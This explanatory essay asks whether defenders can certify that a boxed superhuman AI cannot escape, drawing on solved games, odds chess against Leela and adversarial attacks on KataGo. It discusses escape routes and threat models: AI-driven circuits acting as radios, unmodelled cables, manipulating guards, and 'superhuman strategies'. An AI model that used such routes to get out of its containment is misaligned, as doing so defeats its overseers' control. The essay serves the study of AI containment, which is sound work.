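# Whether defenders can certify that a smarter attacker has no winning move in the real world

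## What it means to prove that a position is lost

AI boxing means confining an AI by limiting its channels to the outside world. A boxed AI might run on a computer with no network connection, send only text to a few named people, and control no machinery or money. The defenders build and guard the box. They cautiously assume that the AI, the attacker, will try to escape or cause effects outside that they have forbidden. Boxing is most appealing when nobody can vouch for the AI's aims, but an AI far more intelligent than its guards may think of exits they haven't, and that is where boxing looks most doubtful.

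The best chess player in the world loses from a bad enough position, even to a mediocre opponent who knows the technique, because there is no good move left to find. Chess players call such a position lost, and they can often prove that it is. If defenders could put a superhuman AI in a lost position, its intelligence would not help it. People dispute whether anyone can prove that an AI confined to a box is in such a position, because they disagree about what the proof must include.

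### For every move, a reply

A position is lost for one side if that side cannot avoid defeat when the other side replies correctly, whatever moves it makes. Spelled out, the definition is a chain. For every move a₁ open to the attacker, the defender has a reply d₁ such that, for every next move a₂, the defender has a reply d₂, and so on until the game is over:

∀a₁ ∃d₁ ∀a₂ ∃d₂ … ∀aₙ ∃dₙ : the defender has won

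The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists". Each reply may depend on everything played so far. *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016) writes chess strategies in this alternating form, including both winning strategies and "unbeatable" ones, which guarantee at least a draw. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in a finite game like chess, with no chance and no hidden information, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Every chess position therefore has a definite value, even if nobody knows it. When the game is keeping an AI in a box, there are no draws, because the AI fails if it stays inside. The defenders therefore need only an unbeatable strategy.

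To prove that the attacker's position is lost, the defender needs only one adequate reply at each turn, but must have one for every move the attacker could make. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) defines a proof of a win in this way, as a finite tree that contains one move at each of the winner's turns and every legal move at each of the opponent's.

A certificate is a checkable argument that a position is lost, covering every move in a stated model of the game. It need not go through the moves one at a time. In Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, the first player has a winning strategy on every square board. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no winning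 strategy, and because Hex cannot end in a draw, the first player must have one. This proof does not list the moves, but it depends on two consequences of the rules, that an extra stone never hurts and that draws are impossible.

### Working backwards from checkmate

Most chess endings have no argument as short as that, and computers certify them by retrograde analysis, which works backward from the end of the game. The program lists every arrangement of a given set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It labels as lost every position in which the side to move is checkmated. It then labels as won every position from which the side to move can reach a lost position, and as lost every position from which all legal moves lead to won positions. It repeats these two steps until no new labels appear, and the remaining positions are draws.

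A fragment of the king and queen against king ending is small enough to work through by hand. White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and it is Black's turn to move. Black is trying to survive, so it plays the attacker's part in the formula.

1. Begin with two checkmates. In one, Black's king stands on b8 and White's queen on b7; in the other, the king stands on d8 and the queen on d7. White's king on c6 protects the queen both times, and the queen covers every square to which Black's king could run. Label both positions lost for Black.
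2. Step back one White move. With the queen still on h7 and White to move, White mates on b7 if Black's king is on b8, and on d7 if it is on d8. Label both positions won for White.
3. Step back one Black move. From c8, Black's king can go only to b8 or d8, because White covers b7, c7 and d7. Both moves lead to positions that already carry the label "won for White", so the position with the king on c8 is lost for Black.
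4. Step back once more. If White's king stands on c5 and it is White's turn, moving it to c6 produces the position from step 3. Label this one won for White.

The label "lost" in step 3 depends on the king moves to b8 and d8 being Black's only legal moves. If Black also had a rook on h1, it could take the queen along the open file, and Black would win. The position would then no longer be lost, even though both king moves would still lose.

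The same sensitivity appears in full-sized tables. *Op1*, an account by the free chess site Lichess of its newest endgame table, gives the example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn. A pawn that reaches the far side may become any of four pieces, so building a correct table for this ending first requires tables for 175 other eight-piece endings. Allowing only queens would cut that number to 8 but make some labels wrong, although positions that force a player to choose a lesser piece are rare. The tables leave out castling because it is hardly ever still possible so late in a game. As a result, they do not contain the checkmate by castling that the composer Erik Pogosyants built a study around.

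A finished table is easy to audit. If it records the number of moves to mate, a second program can take each entry, generate the legal moves and confirm that the neighbouring entries are consistent with it.

### What people have solved so far

Game researchers recognise three degrees of solving a game, set out in *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007). An ultra-weak solution gives the result under perfect play without a strategy for reaching it, as with Hex on large boards. A weak solution adds a strategy from the opening position. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) proposes a degree between weak and strong, which covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player plays optimally.

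Checkers has been weakly solved and is a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and computers worked on the proof from 1989 to 2007, with one long break. Researchers labelled all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer by retrograde analysis, then searched forward from the opening until every line the proof needed reached that database. They could skip most positions because a proof can ignore whatever follows from moves its own side would not choose. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, weakly solved Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions and is also a draw. Connect Four is a win for the first player and has had a complete table of results since 2025. In Go, Kharma and Schintke proved in minutes that Black captures the whole of a 5 × 5 board, and they solved boards of up to 30 points, compared with 361 on a standard board.

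For chess, the tables cover every position with seven pieces or fewer, including kings, except those with castling rights. In 2018, revoof announced the first free version, by Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Coverage of eight-piece positions is partial. The table that Marc Bourzutschky and Lichess put online in 2025 holds positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known label, so this set can be solved without the other eight-piece positions. It makes up 1.3% of the 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach. Lichess does not expect full eight-piece tables soon. The opening position has 32 pieces, and as of December 2026 nobody has proved its value.

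These results differ in how far an outsider can check them. Schaeffer's team stored only the top of its proof, about ten million positions, because the whole tree would have filled many tens of terabytes. The team recomputes the rest on request. Kharma and Schintke released their solver and the exact commands for every run, so anyone can repeat the computation. But they say their proofs are not certificates that others could check independently, and that how to write such certificates under their rules is an open problem.

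### Lost in theory, lost in practice, judged lost

"That position is lost" can mean three things. It can mean that the position is lost against perfect play, which is what the formula expresses and what a table proves. It can also mean that the position is lost against the actual defender, or that experts judge it to be lost.

Grandmasters regularly fail to win positions that are theoretically won. Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew a game in 1976 from a position that the new eight-piece table gives as a win for White, and Lichess describes the win as tricky even with the help of a chess engine. So a position can be lost against perfect play even if the actual opponent fails to win it. But if the actual defender has an answer to everything the attacker could try, those answers are a winning strategy, and the position is also lost against perfect play. "Lost against this defender" is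 the stronger claim, and a box requires it because a reply that exists in principle doesn't help guards who don't find it in time. A run of defeats doesn't prove this claim. Odds matches, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, only show what happened against the moves somebody tried.

Expert judgement has a mixed record. Checkers grandmasters believed for decades that their game was a draw, Othello experts believed the same of theirs, and both were right. But Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling argued in 1851 that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops in a certain defensive formation, and the tables later showed a general win for the bishops, in 78 moves at most. Strong software also misjudges such positions. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* (2022) discusses a position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship in which Black had a forced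 mate in 370 moves and only one move that preserved it. After a minute on a modern laptop with six-piece tables, a strong engine picked the right move but rated Black only slightly better.

### Two ways to lack a certificate

In most of chess, the obstacle is the number of positions. Everybody agrees on the rules, and a program could in principle label every position. But going from seven pieces to eight multiplies the number of positions by almost a hundred. Kharma and Schintke found that on Go boards with at least two rows, the work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added. They estimate that 6 × 6 would take some 50 days or more on one of their machines, and they consider it out of reach without a qualitative advance. Faster computers and better algorithms reduce this obstacle. They cut the time needed to compute the eight-piece checkers databases from seven years the first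 time to one month in 2001.

A certificate can also be missing because the rules are not fully known. Then the prover cannot write out the "for every" in the formula, and more computing power does not supply the missing moves. Go provides a mild and well-understood example of how a difference in rules can change a result. Players need some rule against endless cycles of capture and recapture. An earlier program, MIGOS, used a simple ban that a pass could lift, and under that rule Black captures the entire 4 × 7 board and wins by 28 points. Kharma and Schintke used positional superko, which forbids recreating any earlier position of the whole board, and under that rule Black wins by only 12. When they replayed the line of best play published for MIGOS, they found that after Black's 25th move White has a reply that holds Black to a margin of 3, because the recapture Black needs would repeat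 an earlier position. Both results are correct, but only under the rules each search used.

Under superko, the legal moves depend on how the game reached the current board position, so Kharma and Schintke also worked out when a proof still holds after the legal moves change. It still holds if the losing side has fewer moves available. It may fail if the winning side can no longer make a move the proof relies on, or if the losing side gains a move the proof does not cover.

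In *Logical game*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes chess as mathematics from chess played in the real world. In logical chess, the universe consists only of the board and two disembodied players, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the pieces while they look away. Yudkowsky classes real-world chess as a rich domain, one that is too large for us to search and whose known rules do not let us easily rule outcomes out. He doubts that any physical game is strictly narrow, the opposite of rich, since even a pebble thrown on Earth exerts some pull on the Moon. His indisputable example of a narrow domain is therefore logical tic-tac-toe.

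Logical chess is a closed game because its rules list every possible move, but the room where it is played is an open environment, for which the defender has no complete list. Black, with the king on c8, is lost in the closed game, but White can't infer from this what the person across the table might do with their hands. A physical box is also in an open environment. Its defenders can model it, specifying how many outputs it has and how many people read them, and reason about that model as strictly as about chess. The "for every" in their proof then ranges over the action set, which is everything the model allows the attacker to do. The conclusion holds for the physical box only if the model includes every effect the attacker can really produce, a requirement known as the coverage condition.

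## The optimists' case: enough disadvantage defeats any intelligence

Skill decides a contest only when the two sides are roughly equal in everything else. Optimists about boxing conclude from this that if the defenders take away enough of the AI's resources, its intelligence stops mattering, and nobody needs to know how intelligent it is.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives a bold version of the argument in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. He supposes a machine 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on. If it had only a king and pawns in a game of chess, he expects he would beat it easily, although he is out of practice. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players build bases and armies simultaneously, he thinks a 30-second head start would probably let great human players win consistently.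 Even if the machine thinks 100 times faster, its side of the game runs at the same speed as theirs. Hoel also imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must subdue every nation on Earth without dying. He compares this to starting StarCraft with one drone on a map already covered by enemy bases. He holds that no strategy wins it consistently, partly because chaos and limited data restrict what anyone can plan. He thinks people believe otherwise because they picture a superintelligence as Doctor Who, who could escape from a box buried underground only because the scriptwriters always give him a way out.

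The three examples are not equally well supported. A king and eight pawns against a full army makes 25 pieces, far more than any endgame table covers, so calling the position lost is strictly an expert judgement, though nobody would dispute it. The StarCraft figure is a guess, but someone could test it because the game has fixed rules. Conquer the World has no rulebook, and Hoel bases his verdict on the size of humanity's lead. He also believes that intelligence matters less as games grow more complex, because noise builds up and numbers and position matter more. Yudkowsky's idea of a rich domain suggests the opposite, since a domain too large to search leaves more room for moves the defenders haven't thought of.

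The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman add, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, that people will have AI to help them. They distinguish short-term AI, whose products can be judged on their own (a piece of software, a bridge design), from long-term AI, which plans its own strategy over years. They accept that long-term AI may come to exist, but its opponents would be humans using short-term AI. They compare this to a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. In the chief executive's job they expect extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns, and they cite Swedish army test scores, in which the heads of large companies average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2. They are also sceptical that a very intelligent AI could persuade people to do whatever it wanted,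 and point out how little an adult's intelligence helps in getting a toy away from a child.

Chess gives this argument only mixed support. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines playing alone, but that no major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer contributes anything. This need not matter for a boxed AI, as long as the tools are on the defenders' side, but the defenders would have to depend on and trust tools nearly as capable as the AI they are containing. A reader commenting on the essay also objects that the AI needs only one strategy that works. Barak and Edelman must therefore show that every strategy fails, as the "for every" in the formula for a lost position requires.

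### The inference to boxing

Optimists argue that for any level of intelligence, some handicap is large enough to defeat it. The defenders of a box set the handicap, because they decide what hardware, channels, money and time the AI inside gets. They can therefore make it large enough to leave the AI as helpless as the player with a king and pawns.

Hoel is writing about conquest, but escape is a smaller task. A boxed AI might need only to get one forbidden message out, and a handicap that would stop it from beating all the world's armies might not stop it from doing that. Optimists can answer that an escaped AI would still face Conquer the World, but that is a reason to think we could survive a failed box, not evidence that the box will hold.

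The inference also needs a way to tell how large a handicap is enough. The blogger titotal, an amateur chess player, tested this in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten out of eleven possible points. titotal was rated roughly 1100 and played Stockfish 14, a free chess engine with an estimated rating of 3549. Based on the ratings, titotal had about one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. titotal removed pieces in Lichess's board editor and then played the site's strongest setting, which searched 22 moves deep and took one second per move.

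When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. titotal won two games and lost two when Stockfish was missing both bishops. When Stockfish was missing a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more to win one. Stockfish won every game when it was missing only a knight.

The winning method was to exchange pieces. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), a full army is worth 39 points and an army without its queen 30, a lead of 30%. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. Removing one of the engine's rooks instead helps much less at first, because rooks do little in the opening. By the time titotal's extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

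titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and had called it pointless to go into the details of such a fight. By the same reasoning, titotal says, Stockfish should obviously win without its queen, and it didn't. titotal is careful about how far this goes. The real world has secrets, defections, new technology and far more strategies, all of which favour the more intelligent side, and the experiment says very little about what would count as a queen's worth of advantage there.

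The post also quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to a player near international master level (about 2400), but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who soon loses the advantage by blundering. The value of a handicap therefore depends on how well the defender can use it.

### Engines that play for mistakes

Critics of the experiment objected that Stockfish plays odds games poorly. It chooses the move that works best if the opponent replies as well as Stockfish would. This is sound in an even game, but when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against such replies. It may then pass up a trap that an amateur would fall into and play a dull move that loses a little more slowly. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in odds chess, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves,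 and that the side giving odds must often accept an even worse position to get winning chances.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured the size of this effect with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's ordinary search concentrates on the moves that have turned out well so far, for both players. The longer it searches, the better the replies it expects. Joshi had it play a fixed opponent without its queen, and compared its results with those of a modified search:

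| Positions searched per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, modified search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, searching longer eventually made the results worse. Joshi's modification changes how the program handles the opponent's turns. It searches normally until it has examined the opponent's replies a set number of times, N. From then on, it assigns each reply a a fixed probability of N(a)/N, where N(a) is the number of those N examinations that went to a. If N is 5 and four of the five went to a tempting capture, the program keeps assigning that capture a probability of 4/5, even if deeper search shows that the capture loses. The program still searches its own moves fully, so it steers towards positions in which the natural reply is a mistake.

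Leela's developers had already retrained its neural network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play, as Marcogio9 (2024) describes in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two matches that show the effect. In March 2024, before the retraining, the grandmaster David Navara took knight odds and won six games, lost two and drew two. In December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, played the retrained version and won one game, lost six and drew seven.

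Search-contempt then added around 150 Elo points against humans online. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, played 16 games at knight odds, with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. He won the first game, drew two and lost the match 14–2, a score also reported in The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, considers this a good result by comparison, since other top-50 players had scored 4% in 80 games without a win. Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, although he also had the first move in eight of the 14 games. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose. At queen odds, in even faster games, Nakamura drew his match.

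### What thinking time is worth

All of Nakamura's games were fast, and people overlook things in fast games. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played eight knight-odds games in January 2025 with an hour on his clock and won 4.5–3.5. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that he won the first two by aiming for closed positions with symmetrical pawns, an old weakness of chess engines. In three of his five draws, he had the better position but chose to repeat moves.

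Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports the largest test at slow speeds, held in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. The human players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and earned prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. In 31 games at rook odds, it won 18, drew eight and lost five against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Everyone who beat it had a Lichess accuracy score of at least 97%, a measure of how a player's moves compare with an engine's analysis. Some players scored 90 to 92% and lost. Typically, Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then won through the opponent's further small errors.

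The developers and Kaufman, who supplies the hardware and tunes the settings, publish estimates of the rating a human needs to break even. They rest on very different amounts of play:

| Handicap | Speed | Break-even rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Classical | About 2600 | Estimate by Leela Chess Zero after Jerusalem |
| Rook | Classical | About 2400 | The same, with 31 games at Jerusalem |
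| Two knights | Classical | About 2000 for adults | A guess; five games, mostly against juniors |
| Rook | Blitz | About 2900 | 59 games against players from the world's top 50 |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz | About 2600 | More than 400 games against masters in 2026 |
| Queen | Blitz | Close to 2400 | Developers' summary, December 2025 |

The queen-for-knight figure comes from a public challenge in March 2026, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so he allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, finally won by 20 points to 14 after a losing first day. In the forum thread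 *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves little because players make blind errors far too easily. Kaufman replied that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. He puts the gap between blitz and classical play at about 600 points at rook odds.

Defenders of a box would have one advantage over these players, because a draw is enough for them. The humans in Jerusalem avoided losing in 13 of 31 games, and several participants in the 2026 challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would usually repeat moves when it was still far behind. But Leela took those draws because a draw is a good result for a player who starts without a queen, and an AI that gains nothing from a draw would have no reason to accept one.

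### What experts got wrong about handicaps

The optimists' central claim still holds despite all this. Some handicaps do defeat the engine, and Benjamin and Xiong beat it at handicaps that had defeated other grandmasters. More thinking time also helps the defender a great deal. Another participant in Kaufman's thread pointed out that an engine down a queen for a knight can't win or even draw unless the human errs.

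The handicap needed to beat an engine can be larger than expected. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, valued a pawn at about 200 Elo points. By that estimate AlphaZero, rated about 3500, would play like a 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster would reliably crush it. Yet by the end of 2025 a human needed a rating close to 2400 to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put a point of material at about 70 Elo points, roughly a third of the essay's figure. It valued a rook at 4.6 points and a queen at 9, while Kaufman's estimates a year later were about 4 and 8. According to the report on Jerusalem, everyone thought it obvious for decades that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine in a slow game.

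titotal's experiment is the clearest case. The nine wins out of ten were real, but they were wins against Stockfish. In 2024 the developers already rated Leela's play at queen odds at 2000 to 2700, depending on the speed of the game, while titotal's Lichess ratings were 1200 in blitz and 1600 in slower games. The same player, starting with the same extra queen, should expect to lose most games against it. The rules hadn't changed, and neither had the value of the starting position, which is almost certainly lost for the side without a queen. What had changed was how well the attacker exploited this particular defender, so the earlier wins had never shown that the position was lost against titotal.

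All these estimates of the necessary handicap were too low. Chess players corrected them by losing games. Leela's odds bots had played more than a million games by December 2025, and each defeat took only a few minutes of the loser's time. The guards of a superhuman AI can't calibrate a box this way if they can't recover from the first escape. They could instead impose a much larger handicap than their best estimate calls for, as engineers and cryptographers do when they add a safety margin. It is hard to infer from chess how large that margin should be, because the experts underestimated the handicap by this much even though they knew the complete rules.

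### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In odds chess the weaker player gets extra material, but in Go researchers have found a way to beat a far stronger side that has no handicap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained an adversary program purely by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

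Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The trick worked only when KataGo did little or no search. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a new adversary. This one gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The new adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, yet it loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned the method and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

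The weakness has been hard to remove even though everyone now knows about it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training from December 2022. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but after some retraining the adversary won 92% of the time with a slight variant of the same strategy. Against a later version from May 2024, another variant won 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
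- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat it. It came to lose only a few percent of games to attacks it had seen. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at a moderate level of search.
- They also built a professional-level program on a different kind of neural network, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design. Ring attacks beat that one too.

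The defences helped somewhat, since attacks took more compute when the defender searched more. But the researchers also found a new weakness, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and needs to recapture one, but the superko rule against repeated positions makes the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids.

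Optimists can take some comfort from these results, because they show people of ordinary ability beating a superhuman machine. But defenders who box an AI are in KataGo's dominant position, and the AI is the attacker looking for a single weakness. KataGo had nearly every advantage a defender could ask for. It was much the better player, it had more computing power, and it had the full list of legal moves, which the adversaries always kept to. The correct replies to the ring attack are easy for a human player to find. KataGo could have played them at any time, and nobody had learned from its years of superhuman play that it wouldn't.

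## The counter-reply: defenders do not have the list of moves

KataGo lost to programs that played only legal moves. Its developers couldn't examine every move an adversary might make, but they knew from the rules of Go which moves were possible. People guarding an AI in a physical box have no such list, and Yudkowsky bases his reply to the optimists on this difference. A king and pawns lose to a full army under the rules of chess, but those rules don't limit what an AI in a box can do.

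### Rich domains

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, when we can't search it and its known rules don't let us easily rule outcomes out. Richness also comes in degrees. His examples run from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess and logical Go to real-world tic-tac-toe, then to the human brain, the internet and the real world. A game of tic-tac-toe between two people in a room is therefore richer than Go as a mathematical game.

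The second condition matters more for boxing. Nobody can search all of logical chess, but its rules guarantee that a player with only a king can never give checkmate. The proof that the first player can win at Hex also requires no search. Where the known rules provide limits like these, defenders can write a certificate without searching every move.

Yudkowsky thinks defenders rarely have the list of an attacker's possible moves. *real is rich*, an entry in the online reference Arbital, states that almost all real-world problems lie in rich domains, or may for all we know, because most things in the world are connected to many others. A player losing a real game of chess might sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated, or find an entirely different way to get what winning was supposed to bring. A machine might force badly designed circuits to act as a radio and get help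 over a nearby wireless network.

Because "almost all" is vague, Yudkowsky proposes a probability of at least 1/3 that any superintelligence is "cognitively uncontainable" if its options are more complicated than those of a machine that only reports what is provable. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an agent as uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or predict sharply what it can and can't do. This is a weaker claim than a forecast that the agent will escape. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but the novice still knows that the program won't reach out and upset the board. Yudkowsky does not derive the 1/3 from anything; it is the minimum uncertainty he thinks we should have.

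### Strategies we would not recognise

Some strategies are missing from our list because we haven't thought of them, and others because we don't know the facts that make them work. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win by strategies we would not recognise as winning even if someone showed them to us. The Arbital entry uses the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a proposal to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. They wouldn't expect an air conditioner to cool anything, even if they saw a sketch of one or happened to draw the exact blueprint, because they don't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

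This undermines a move-by-move proof in two ways. The defenders leave the move off their list, and if somebody suggests it, they mark it as harmless.

Yudkowsky gives reasons for and against thinking that a superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable for us. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and the ways people have found to exploit it have often been surprising. Earlier centuries could not have contained later ones, even though everyone was human, and he asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. On the other side, we know the rules of chemistry so precisely that we can expect no intelligence to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. He also counts the absence of visible aliens as weak evidence on this side, because undiscovered physics that allowed faster-than-light travel would make it harder to explain why none have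 reached us.

He leaves the matter open for boxes. He imagines an AI in a computational sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) with no rich output channels and everything else arranged as well as possible. He asks how confident anyone could reasonably be that the sandbox contains it, and whether the answer is closer to 20% or 80%. Even 80% is much too low for a guarantee that is supposed to work like a proof.

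### The same lock, a better burglar

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar worry by considering ordinary employment. He distinguishes two ways of controlling an AI's circumstances. One is to control its options by limiting what it could do even if it tried, for example by running it on a computer without internet access. Boxing mainly works this way. The other is to control its incentives by arranging things so that it wouldn't benefit from misbehaving, for example because people would notice and respond.

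People use both methods on each other all the time. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. Carlsmith pays Bob for the work, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and relies on legal and social pressure to discourage theft. But if Bob were a better hacker, he might get into the account without Carlsmith knowing. If he were better at avoiding detection, the threat of punishment would deter him less.

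In chess, a grandmaster and a beginner have the same legal moves from the same position, but Bob's moves depend on his abilities, so his employer can't list them by inspecting the lock. Carlsmith concludes that security, monitoring and enforcement have to keep pace with the AI's capabilities, though he adds that other AI systems could help provide them.

Carlsmith's later essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* calls the central difficulty "superhuman strategies". These include plans that people could not have come up with and plans that people can't recognise as a problem even while the AI is carrying them out. People working alone therefore can't ensure in advance that an AI's surroundings offer it no way to seize power. Carlsmith considers this the main reason AI alignment researchers have traditionally been sceptical of boxing.

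### When a proof about the model applies to the world

The coverage condition can be stated exactly. Let R be the set of all the things the attacker can really do, and M the action set of the defenders' model. A modelled action m represents a real action r if r is harmless in the world whenever m is harmless in the model. The condition is then:

∀r ∈ R ∃m ∈ M : m represents r

Suppose the defenders have proved every action in M harmless. By the coverage condition, every real action r has some m in M that represents it. Since m is harmless, r is harmless too. If no m represents r, the proof does not show that r is harmless. The same is true if the model contains something that looks like r but leaves out the feature that makes r dangerous. In a game of many turns, the coverage condition must hold at every turn.

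In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a theorem of this kind for the software through which an AI agent acts on other systems. They show that the software will produce only events that the safety policy permits, even if the AI can choose any action of the declared type at any step. The proof, which a computer has checked, therefore needs no assumptions about the AI's aims or intelligence. To apply the theorem to a running system, Moon and Varshney must also assume that every externally visible effect available to the AI passes through the declared interface and corresponds to an event in the model. They call this assumption effect exclusivity, and they don't prove it but list it among the things that users of the theorem have to trust. The guarantee doesn't cover effects that arise from bugs in the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware.

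A correct proof can overlook a way out of the box. For example, suppose a boxed computer has three outputs according to its wiring diagram: a screen, a printer and a network socket. The defenders prove that a filter keeps every forbidden message off the screen, that the printer accepts only pages a guard has approved, and that the socket has no power. Their action set covers every use of these three outputs, and they have proved each use harmless.

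The electrician who installed the computer also left a maintenance cable in the wall and didn't draw it on the diagram. The proof contains no error, so checking it again, even on a faster computer, won't reveal the cable. The AI gets a message out only if the cable is live and it finds a way to use it, and the proof mentions neither condition. If either condition fails, the AI stays in the box, although the proof hasn't shown that it must.

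### Putting numbers on the gap

Some simple bookkeeping keeps these possibilities apart. The formula that follows is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Assume that the proof about the model is correct, so the attacker can't win by any move in the model. The chance that it wins anyway is

(1−c) · h · f

Here c is the chance that the model covers everything the attacker can really do. If it doesn't, h is the chance that it leaves out a winning move. If it does leave one out, f is the chance that the attacker finds such a move and carries it out. Each factor takes the previous one as given, so the formula doesn't assume independence.

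Suppose, using invented numbers, that the defenders are 90% sure their diagram is complete (c = 0.9). If it isn't, they think there is a 50% chance that a usable exit exists (h = 0.5), and a 20% chance that the attacker would find and use it (f = 0.2). The chance of escape is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%. A more intelligent attacker would have a higher f, but f can't exceed 1, so the chance of escape in this example can't exceed 5%. If the defenders estimate c and h for anything a program could do on that hardware, then (1−c)·h limits the chance of escape for an attacker of any intelligence. If that limit is low enough, it provides the defence the optimists wanted, which would work without anyone knowing how intelligent the AI is.

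Yudkowsky's question about the sandbox concerns this ceiling. In the example, the defenders are 95% confident that the box has no usable exit, which is well above the higher of his two figures. Whether that confidence is justified depends mostly on c, which they have to estimate using the same knowledge of the building that they used to draw the diagram.

The reasoning has a precedent in work on natural and technological disasters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report estimates the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

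P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|¬A)·P(¬A)

Suppose the reported risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If the argument behind that figure has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. One in a thousand is, if anything, too low for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting.

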